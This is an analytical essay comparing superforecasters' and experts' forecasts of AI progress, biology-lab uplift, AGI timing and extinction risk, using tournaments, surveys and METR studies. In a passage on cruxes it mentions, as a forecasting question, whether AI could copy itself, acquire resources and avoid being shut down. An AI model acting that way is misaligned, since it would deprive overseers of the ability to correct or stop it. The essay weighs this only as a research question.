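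The ranking also depends on which experts are included. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Superforecasters' answers to LEAP's question were largely similar to the experts' median of 60% by 2040, so superforecasters seem to have expected success much earlier than the researchers. The comparison is imperfect, because LEAP's question also counted substantial help from AI and its panel answered eight months later, after AI had won Olympiad gold. Still, the result gives little support to the claim that researchers were generally better forecasters. Todd's own probability of 7% by the end of 2027 was below the LEAP experts' 10%.

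Todd gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% for the end of 2025, while FRI reported 33%, a difference of three problems. Both scores are well above what Todd (23%) and the median expert had forecast for the end of 2026, so the forecasts were too low whichever score is correct.

Todd's choice of date also makes the early results look more one-sided than the final record will be, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by October but can't prove too high until the deadline passes. Suppose ten forecasts are equally likely to be too low or too high, and AI passes four of them by October and one more by the end of the year. An October review would find four underestimates and no overestimates, while the final record would show five of each. Cotra's August assessment has the same problem. This doesn't excuse the very large misses in mathematics.

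Todd includes some evidence on the other side. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may be too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Company leaders

Company leaders seem slightly too optimistic or badly wrong, depending on which of their forecasts are counted. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) estimated that even at Anthropic, AI had probably written closer to 50% of the code that staff added to shared projects, though some teams had reached 90%.

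Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code to come true after nine to 15 months. A commentator who had expected the prediction to look laughable wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a year after Amodei spoke, that AI might well be writing 90% of new code by then. AI's share of code is easy to inflate, because AI can produce large amounts of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

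This example fits Todd's rule that events which company leaders expect in six months take six to 18 months. A threefold delay adds only a year to a six-month forecast, but it would stretch a five-year forecast to 15 years. Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* discusses another of Amodei's forecasts, that AI would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei thought this possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030, so it is too early to judge him wrong.

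Other sources give company leaders a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, and only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The four misses include Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

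Company leaders have also made good forecasts that this list leaves out. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. But Wright (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time Before AI* that Altman has acknowledged being too optimistic about how quickly people would adopt AI. Leaders of AI companies know about unreleased models, which should help them predict capabilities, but they also gain when investors and customers expect rapid progress.

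### What a fair comparison requires

The AI Digest participants did much better on benchmarks than the XPT superforecasters, but they had an easier task because they forecast only about one year ahead. The XPT participants forecast two to three years ahead on most of the AI questions that have resolved. An error in the assumed rate of progress grows with time, so the same person could look fairly accurate in the first contest and badly wrong in the second. Suppose a benchmark score is 30% and its odds double every year, but a forecaster expects them to grow by only 50% each year. After one year the forecast is 39% and the actual score is 46%, a gap of seven points. After three years the forecast is 59% and the actual score is 77%, a gap of 18 points.

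The AI Digest participants had also seen two more years of rapid progress, and some had just watched o3 raise a record from 2% to 24%. Anyone answering in 2025 knew that the 2022 forecasts had been too low. The benchmarks were also different. An AI Digest median of 40% is therefore not evidence that these participants would have given higher forecasts than superforecasters did in 2022.

AI Digest's participants chose to take part, and most found the survey through sources that people interested in AI already followed. Their accuracy might come from knowledge of AI, from a general expectation of fast progress that happened to be right for 2025, or from the inclusion of some particularly good forecasters. People with short and long timelines scored similarly, which is evidence against the second explanation, but the scores are based on only five benchmarks.

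Choosing whom to score after the outcome is known can make luck look like skill. Suppose 20 commentators each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of them gets all five right is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47%.

If people later remember only that commentator, they will think they have found an excellent forecaster. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because it includes everyone who answered, and *AI 2027* at least recorded its predictions beforehand. Lists of public predictions are more useful if someone compiles them before the outcomes are known and later scores every entry.

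A fair test would give every group the same questions on the same day, with the same deadlines and up-to-date starting scores. Organisers would offer equal time and rewards, and compare medians from groups of equal size, since larger groups cancel more individual errors. They would choose the participants and the scoring rule in advance, and count both overestimates and underestimates after the deadlines passed. They could also brief a random half of the superforecasters on recent AI trends to test whether knowledge of AI matters.

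LEAP already meets several of these conditions, because its groups answer the same questions in the same survey. But it would need many independent results to detect a modest difference. Suppose the gap between two groups' Brier scores averages 0.05 and varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. For the average gap to be twice its standard error, the test needs

(2 × 0.2 / 0.05)² = 64

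independent questions. If the gaps on different AI questions have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of questions from the same period is worth only five independent ones. Organisers would therefore have to repeat the test over many years, or include other fast-moving technologies whose progress doesn't depend on the same AI models.

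## Whether benchmark errors carry over to AI's effects and to advanced AI

People usually care about benchmark scores because of what they imply about AI's effects, such as whether it will help amateurs do dangerous work or one day threaten humanity. Someone who underestimates how fast scores will rise may still judge those effects well. Two studies of AI in biology give conflicting evidence on this, because forecasters underestimated AI on a written test but overestimated it in a real laboratory.

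### A written virology test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had invited for their strong results in geopolitical tournaments. Participants estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written problems about troubleshooting experiments. Their median answer was after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

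This error mattered by the forecasters' own estimates. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, but a 1.5% chance if AI had matched the top team by early 2026. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Someone who believed both numbers could have given such an early match at most a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5), and would have had to raise their risk estimate fivefold once it happened.

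### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A written test can't show whether AI helps a beginner do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in.

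The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters.

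The trial had so little statistical power because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73%.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but the estimate makes a very large benefit unlikely.

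Models that did so well on a written test may have helped so little because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, which a model might have used to find a mistake. But participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so lack of use is probably not the whole explanation.

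The trial may also understate what AI could do for someone with more time. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, wrote for METR (2026) that people may be slow to learn how to use the models well, and that outsiders may need months to build tools around them. AI companies released four new leading models during the trial. The trial therefore measured how novices performed with mid-2025 models over eight weeks, and later models could help more.

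### Forecasts of the trial

FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column below is the forecast with AI divided by the forecast without it.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
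|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters were closest to both success rates. Their forecast for the group without AI was nearly right, but their forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 0.4%.

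Superforecasters predicted how many novices would succeed better than virologists did. The virologists greatly overestimated the number, perhaps because the tasks seemed easy to people who already knew how to do them. However, the virologists came closer on how much AI would help. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double it. The observed ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.8, and the pooled estimate was 1.4.

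The differences between the groups are also statistically weak. Parry and colleagues found no significant difference between superforecasters and all the experts combined in either forecast (*p* = 0.24 with AI, *p* = 0.73 without). When they repeatedly resampled their respondents to test how stable the ranking was, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in just over three quarters of the samples.

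Individual forecasters' scores on 12 questions with known outcomes provide somewhat stronger evidence. The best 15 people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, ten or more superforecasters would reach the top 15 only about 1.6% of the time. But the researchers admit that their cut-off was arbitrary, and a single disappointing trial improves the scores of everyone who expects low numbers. Expecting low numbers had also helped superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture.

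After learning the results, respondents predicted a 7% success rate with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 figure is close to a forecast of no change, and half the respondents gave a number between 6% and 7.5%. They agreed closely partly because they had all seen the same result and one another's forecasts. That result was based on four successes, so their agreement is little reason for confidence.

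### What happened to the risk estimates

Experts had said that the risk of a large human-caused outbreak would rise fivefold if AI matched the virology team, and the second survey allows a rough check on that forecast. By then o3 had matched the team and FRI had published the result. Yet the median respondent still put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. After respondents learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%.

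Forecasters seem to have taken the virology test less seriously once AI had passed it, although the two surveys had different participants and some in the second may not have heard about o3. They could be right, since the trial showed that an AI with a high score doesn't necessarily give novices much practical ability. But someone who lowers the importance of every test after AI passes it will never have to change a forecast about AI's effects. It is better to decide in advance which results would matter. The second survey asked forecasters to do this for future trials, and their median risk forecast rose to 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

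### Forecasts of AGI and extinction

There are no trials to check forecasts about advanced AI against. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that AGI would exist by 2030, and domain experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom will decide whether AGI exists for this question, so the outcome depends partly on one person's standards. Both groups also predicted when an AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which it must convince judges in conversation that it is human. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2045.

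The groups differed by nearly as large a factor on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the XPT defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%. The expectation of slow AI progress that led to errors in the benchmark forecasts does not seem to explain all of this gap. When FRI asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median rose only to 1%, as Astral Codex Ten reported.

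The gap between the groups can therefore be split into two factors:

3 / 0.38 = (1 / 0.38) × (3 / 1) ≈ 2.6 × 3.

If the superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise by a factor of 2.6 but would still be only a third of the experts' 3%. The true remaining gap is probably larger, because the experts' figure was not conditional on AGI arriving. Measured this way, timing explains at most about half of the disagreement. The rest is about what AGI would do and whether people could control it. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster in the XPT, similarly guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become.

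This calculation treats AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2069 as equally dangerous, but an earlier arrival would leave less time to make AGI safe. A superforecaster who became convinced of AGI by 2030 might therefore give an estimate above 1%. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few XPT participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not. Metaculus users had meanwhile raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%.

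### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

FRI hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were about as worried about AI as the others.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.3, and luck accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. The correlation that researchers would expect to see is then

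0.3 × √0.4 ≈ 0.19.

About 110 people finished the tournament. With a sample that size, a correlation must exceed about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss a true correlation of that size about half the time. Only four of the 38 questions were about what AI systems could do.

The finding does rule out the simple argument that superforecasters must be right about extinction because they are better forecasters, as well as the reverse argument that the people who worried most had proved more accurate in general. Tetlock's long-range study of borders and nuclear proliferation doesn't settle the matter either, since specialists beat generalists on only one of the two subjects.

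Waiting to see whether humanity survives to 2100 will not help much in judging which group forecast better. The experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, a ratio of 1.03, so survival would barely favour the superforecasters. Comparing the groups therefore requires looking at the steps between today's benchmarks and an extreme outcome.

### A pilot study of faster AI research

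One such step is AI speeding up AI research. In 2025, METR and FRI ran a pilot survey on this with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts had done AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. The superforecasters had qualified in the same ways as those in LEAP.

The survey measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms have halved the amount needed for a given performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would require the yearly growth factor to be cubed, so fivefold growth a year, for example, would have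 to become 125-fold.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up before 2029 | 8% | 20% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 18% | 20.5% |
| Each of four extreme social outcomes | below 0.5% | above 18% |

The groups nearly agreed about the speed-up in research once they assumed that AI could do long research projects. Both thought that AI beating people at day-long tasks would be much less informative, since many of them already expected it by 2027. So most of their disagreement about the speed-up was about whether AI would become good enough at research, which people can observe.

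Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. The extreme outcomes included a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The gap remained even when participants assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts mostly took fast progress to mean AGI, and AGI to mean huge changes in energy use. Superforecasters doubted that AGI would lead to such changes, citing physical limits and human intervention. Similarly, in the XPT, assuming AGI closed only part of the gap.

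The pilot had few participants, their answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more, and METR called the results only suggestive. The experts were also not typical AI researchers, so the pilot can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

### Is the speed-up already happening?

In late 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other laboratories. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

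Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. The blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic might instead have got a one-time benefit from a new way of training models to reason. OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast a year earlier, in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause, and that change is usually attributed to the new training method. This explanation fits the lower estimate for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributed the acceleration it found, on three of four measures, to reasoning models.

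OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) analysed how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code after pretraining, before any further training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) replied that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was now catching up. The pilot's designers had also decided against measuring prediction error, because it misses improvements from later training.

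This evidence doesn't settle the pilot's main question. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by 1 January 2027, and it must contain six years of progress at the old pace. If 2027 brings two years' worth, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, 2028 would have to bring four, so the acceleration would have to continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate its own research sooner than he did before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. The evidence makes the superforecasters' 8% look low, but it is also consistent with progress falling short of threefold.

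### The case for trusting superforecasters less

The benchmark errors matter most for later forecasts that depend on the same beliefs. McCluskey recalled that many XPT superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They also remembered technologies, such as the internet, that had affected economic growth less than people predicted. If a forecaster expected low scores on MATH because they thought AI was mostly hype, and gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance for the same reason, the MATH result is evidence against both forecasts, and the forecaster can revise the second without waiting until 2030.

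Superforecasters earned their record on short-term questions about politics, so it is a weak reason to trust their long-run forecasts about AI. The closest available evidence on AI is the benchmark questions they got wrong. The virology survey adds another error of the same kind, made after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI. The forecasters in that survey had themselves linked the test to a higher risk, so they can't easily dismiss it as irrelevant.

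How much should the forecasts change? If the four AI results in the XPT count as one event, they favour the experts over superforecasters by about 2.5 to 1. Someone who began by trusting the groups equally would then give the experts 71% of the weight. The combined estimate of extinction risk would be

0.29 × 0.38% + 0.71 × 3% ≈ 2.2%,

up from 1.7% with equal weights. The chance of AGI by 2030 would rise from 5% to 6.7%. These are modest changes, and they assume that accuracy on benchmarks carries over completely to long-run questions. Trusting only the experts would raise the two figures no further than 3% and 9%.

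A larger revision needs a different argument, which is that both groups' benchmark medians were too low, so both may also have underestimated AGI. This argument is reasonable for dates, and superforecasters have since revised theirs. LEAP's superforecasters gave a median of 2047 for AGI, assuming it comes this century. The argument is much less convincing for extinction, because benchmark scores don't settle most of what the groups disagreed about.

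People can also move only part of the way toward a group's forecast. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. After the XPT he lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, still far above either group's. He gave the forecasters some weight because of their record, but not full weight because he was unimpressed by the arguments that McCluskey had heard from other participants.

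### The case for keeping their caution about effects

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing argument that a benchmark measures something much narrower than usefulness. They separate advances in AI methods from the products built with them and from the adoption of those products. Each step takes time, because organisations have to change how they work, and in risky settings they have good reasons to go slowly. Passing a bar exam, for example, shows little about whether a model can do a lawyer's job. On this view, a forecaster could be badly wrong about how well AI would do on the exam and still be right to expect little change in the legal profession.

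On this argument, benchmark scores in particular would also rise surprisingly fast, because developers can train a model for tasks that have clear answers, and automatic marking makes it easy to try again. Much useful work has no clear answers and can't be marked automatically. METR found that software project maintainers would not accept about half of the AI-written fixes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests, according to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*. A model could therefore score 80% on the benchmark but produce acceptable fixes for only about 40% of the problems. In biology, Epoch AI has warned that benchmarks almost always miss many real-world complexities, even when their designers try to capture practical laboratory skills.

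People can also act to reduce a danger. In the virology survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to do certain dangerous laboratory work. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies and suppliers of synthetic DNA also adopted safeguards. A forecaster who expects such measures can accept a high forecast for capability and still give a low one for harm, as superforecasters did in the METR pilot.

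The laboratory trial is the best single piece of evidence for this view, but the history of AI coding tools is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down in METR's first trial, but newer data in a METR progress report (2026) suggest that later models speed them up considerably. The gap between benchmarks and usefulness in coding was therefore partly a short delay. If AI's help in the laboratory follows the same course, a forecast of 11% success in 2030 will be much too low.

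Some of the claimed gains in software are nonetheless smaller than they appear. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa concludes that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, a large gain but far less than eightfold. A separate METR review (2026) cites self-reported gains of about twofold and fourfold, from two sources that both urge great caution.

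Revenue is a useful test because it measures what customers pay for AI, not how well models score. The leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was almost twice what participants in AI Digest's survey had forecast, so caution about benchmarks did not turn out to be a good reason to expect low demand. This is evidence against a strong version of the argument, that models with high scores produce little that anyone wants. Some customers may be experimenting with tools they will later drop, but that alone can't easily explain revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year.

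Revenue of $30 billion a year is about 0.03% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion. Forecasters who expected no large effect on total output by then were right. But small effects now are poor evidence about later ones if growth continues. If revenue kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would reach $1 trillion, or about 1% of today's world output, in another two and a quarter years. A forecaster who expects AI's economic effects to stay small therefore needs a reason to think that growth will slow soon, just as one who predicts a low benchmark score does.

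The benchmark errors are therefore a reason to distrust superforecasters' low forecasts for the speed of AI research, where models have become useful fairly soon after their scores rose. The errors are a much weaker reason to dismiss their doubts that energy use will double in a year, since that would require power stations, fuel and factories as well as capable software. Several XPT questions that resolve in 2030 fall between these two cases, including labor force participation in rich countries and software's share of US output. FRI can then check how well the superforecasters who misjudged progress on MATH predicted some of AI's economic effects.

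## Explanations for the low AI forecasts, tested against the evidence

Each team in the XPT had to summarise the arguments behind its members' forecasts, so there is a written record of why many forecasters expected slow progress. Hadshar collected the arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. The summaries show what the teams disagreed about, but seldom whether an argument came from a superforecaster or an expert.

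### What the teams wrote

One team described its main disagreement as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Members who took the long view said that people had been thinking about AI for about 75 years and had often predicted success too early. Several teams cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an example. Others replied that AI researchers had recently reached milestones sooner than expected, and that the median date on one Metaculus question about AGI had moved six years closer in 2022.

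Some forecasters distrusted trend lines altogether. One team wrote that earlier AI methods had also brought rapid gains before reaching their limits, and that nobody on the steep part of an S-curve can tell when it will level off. That is true, but it justifies a wide range of forecasts rather than low ones, because progress may level off later than expected as well as sooner.

The teams had also heard the case for fast progress. One team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Hadshar quotes a comment from another team that listed Minerva among four recent systems that most researchers would have thought very unlikely ten years earlier. So at least some participants knew about Minerva, even if many of those who gave low forecasts for MATH in the first stage did not.

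### Forecasts of spending and algorithms

Participants also forecast two causes of AI progress: spending on the largest training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Hadshar compared their answers with the inputs to Epoch AI's May 2023 model of AI timelines.

| Input | Superforecasters | XPT experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
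| Yearly growth in that cost | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times | 1.6–4.5 times |

About a third of these experts worked in fields unrelated to AI or existential risk. The ranges were also calculated differently, but the superforecasters' ranges and Epoch's don't overlap. Multiplying the two growth rates at the top of the superforecasters' ranges gives about 1.8 times a year (1.11 × 1.58). Multiplying the two at the bottom of Epoch's ranges gives about 2.2 (1.34 × 1.62).

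One team said it based its lower cost estimates on current projects "with a modest multiplier". Another thought costs had levelled off, because GPT-3 cost only $4.6 million when the earlier trend implied at least $200 million by 2021. Others expected technology companies to cut their budgets, or laboratories to run out of training text. One team predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla.

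OpenAI has since said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than two months before the tournament closed. If its leaked cost of $63 million is right, the largest training run had already cost almost twice what the median superforecaster expected by the end of 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024) put the computing cost of Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, at $191 million. That is 5.5 times the superforecasters' median, an increase that would take about 16 years at 11% growth a year.

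*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That is 140% a year, faster than the top of Epoch's range.

The superforecasters' growth rates are less unreasonable than they look, because they are averages for 2024 to 2050. If spending started at $60 million and grew by 91% a year for those 26 years, it would reach about $1,300 trillion, more than ten times today's world output. Growth has to slow well before then, so someone could expect a few years of rapid growth followed by a long plateau and still forecast a low average. But most superforecasters did not expect the initial rapid growth, since their median forecast for 2024 was $35 million.

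### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI tried to find out why informed people disagreed so much about AI. This was the project Karger described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. Half of the 22 participants were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The other half were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

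The sceptics read the case for concern and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the public and political response to AI, not the sceptics' arguments.

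Participants and staff also proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers might change people's minds and would usually be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. In a typical pair of opponents, one put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%, and learning the answer to this crux would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one percentage point.

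Most of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried 88%). But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the sceptics were "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly". The worried group started from a different precedent, the many species that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the groups might differ in their use of theory because of the positions they were defending,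 since people who expect a break with the past need a theory to explain it, while those who expect continuity can point to history.

FRI chose these participants because they disagreed about catastrophe, so the project can't show directly why superforecasters underestimated scores on MATH. It does suggest a possible cause, an expectation of slow change, which can be tested against other forecasts.

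### A reference class of slower technologies

If superforecasters compared AI with technologies that advance more slowly, they should have forecast less progress than the recent trend implied, even when they knew the trend. They did so for algorithms, in the XPT question about how efficiently researchers could train a system to classify images. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.72 a year, but the top of the superforecasters' range was a factor of 1.58 a year.

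At least some participants chose this deliberately. One team extended the trend and calculated that efficiency would reach 382 times its original level by 2024 and 9,768 times by 2030. Another team recorded the objection that such rapid improvement is "often very hard to sustain" and usually returns to the average. Adjusting a forecast toward the average is the correction Kahneman and Tversky recommend, but it makes forecasts too low whenever a trend continues.

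The superforecasters' forecasts for green technology were too high, whereas a general bias toward no change would have made those forecasts low too. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that plants removing carbon dioxide directly from the air were capturing about 10,000 tonnes a year. The figure for 2024 was the same, but the superforecasters had predicted a 32-fold increase.

One possible reason is that companies had published construction plans with dates. The oil company Occidental, for example, expected to open a plant in late 2024 that could capture up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. AI companies had published no similar plans for their next models' scores on MATH. Forecasters may have trusted a schedule more than a trend line, which doesn't explain why progress should continue.

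The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of this explanation. Superforecasters seem to discount measured trends, and they expected less progress than experts did in both AI and green technology, but they don't always expect a technology to stay as it is.

### Starting from the latest number

Another explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first number considered. Forecasters who anchor on the current state of the art will raise their forecasts when someone sets a new record, but will still expect too little further progress. This fits the XPT forecasts for MATH, which rose sharply between stages and were still too low. It also fits the 2026 time-horizon forecast and the Metaculus tournament, where crowd forecasts drifted toward current scores. The team that described its cost estimates as current costs with a modest multiplier came close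 to describing anchoring.

In the AI Digest survey, people who answered after o3's record gave higher FrontierMath forecasts than those who answered before it, which suggests that the starting number influences forecasts. But the survey didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, and o3 was also real evidence of faster progress, so anchoring may explain only part of the difference.

Carbon capture is again the exception, because forecasters who anchored on 10,000 tonnes would have been right. Anchoring also doesn't explain why experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters, unless the experts knew about newer results. They may have known about them in the first stage of the MATH forecast, but everyone could have seen Minerva's score by the final stage, and a gap between the two groups remained.

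### Too little knowledge of AI

Critics in the AI safety field often say that superforecasters are intelligent and reasonable but know little about AI. Some who have asked superforecasters about AI say that many had never considered why it might transform the world. These critics don't think predicting elections well is a reason to trust someone on a technical subject.

Some of the sceptics in FRI's project admitted that they knew little about what they were forecasting. One sceptic, either a superforecaster or an expert, wrote "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here" when forecasting the price of computing power, and invited corrections. Another said the subject was far from their understanding and that they were relying mostly on rough estimates of current trends.

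If lack of knowledge caused the errors, experts should have made much smaller ones. They did better on all four AI questions in the XPT, but they still underestimated progress. The median superforecaster thought AI would first win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. AI did it in 2025. If the groups differed only in knowledge, knowing as much as the experts would have halved the superforecasters' ten-year error.

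Even that estimate may be too high, because the experts differed from the superforecasters in other ways. Many had ties to effective altruism, so some may have expected fast progress before they knew much about the technology. And the experts' forecasts of spending growth, at 6% to 20% a year, were not much better than the superforecasters'.

The later surveys also fit the view that lack of knowledge can explain some of the gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022, but not the errors they shared. After ChatGPT's release, anyone who read the news learned more about AI, and by 2025 the two groups gave similar answers to most of LEAP's questions. AI then exceeded both groups' median forecasts on several benchmarks.

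People who defend superforecasters reply that many questions about AI also depend on regulation, business and how quickly people adopt new tools, and nobody is an expert in all of these. This is a good reason to consult generalists about AI's effects on society, but it is less relevant to predicting the highest score on a mathematics test.

### Poor intuition for exponential growth

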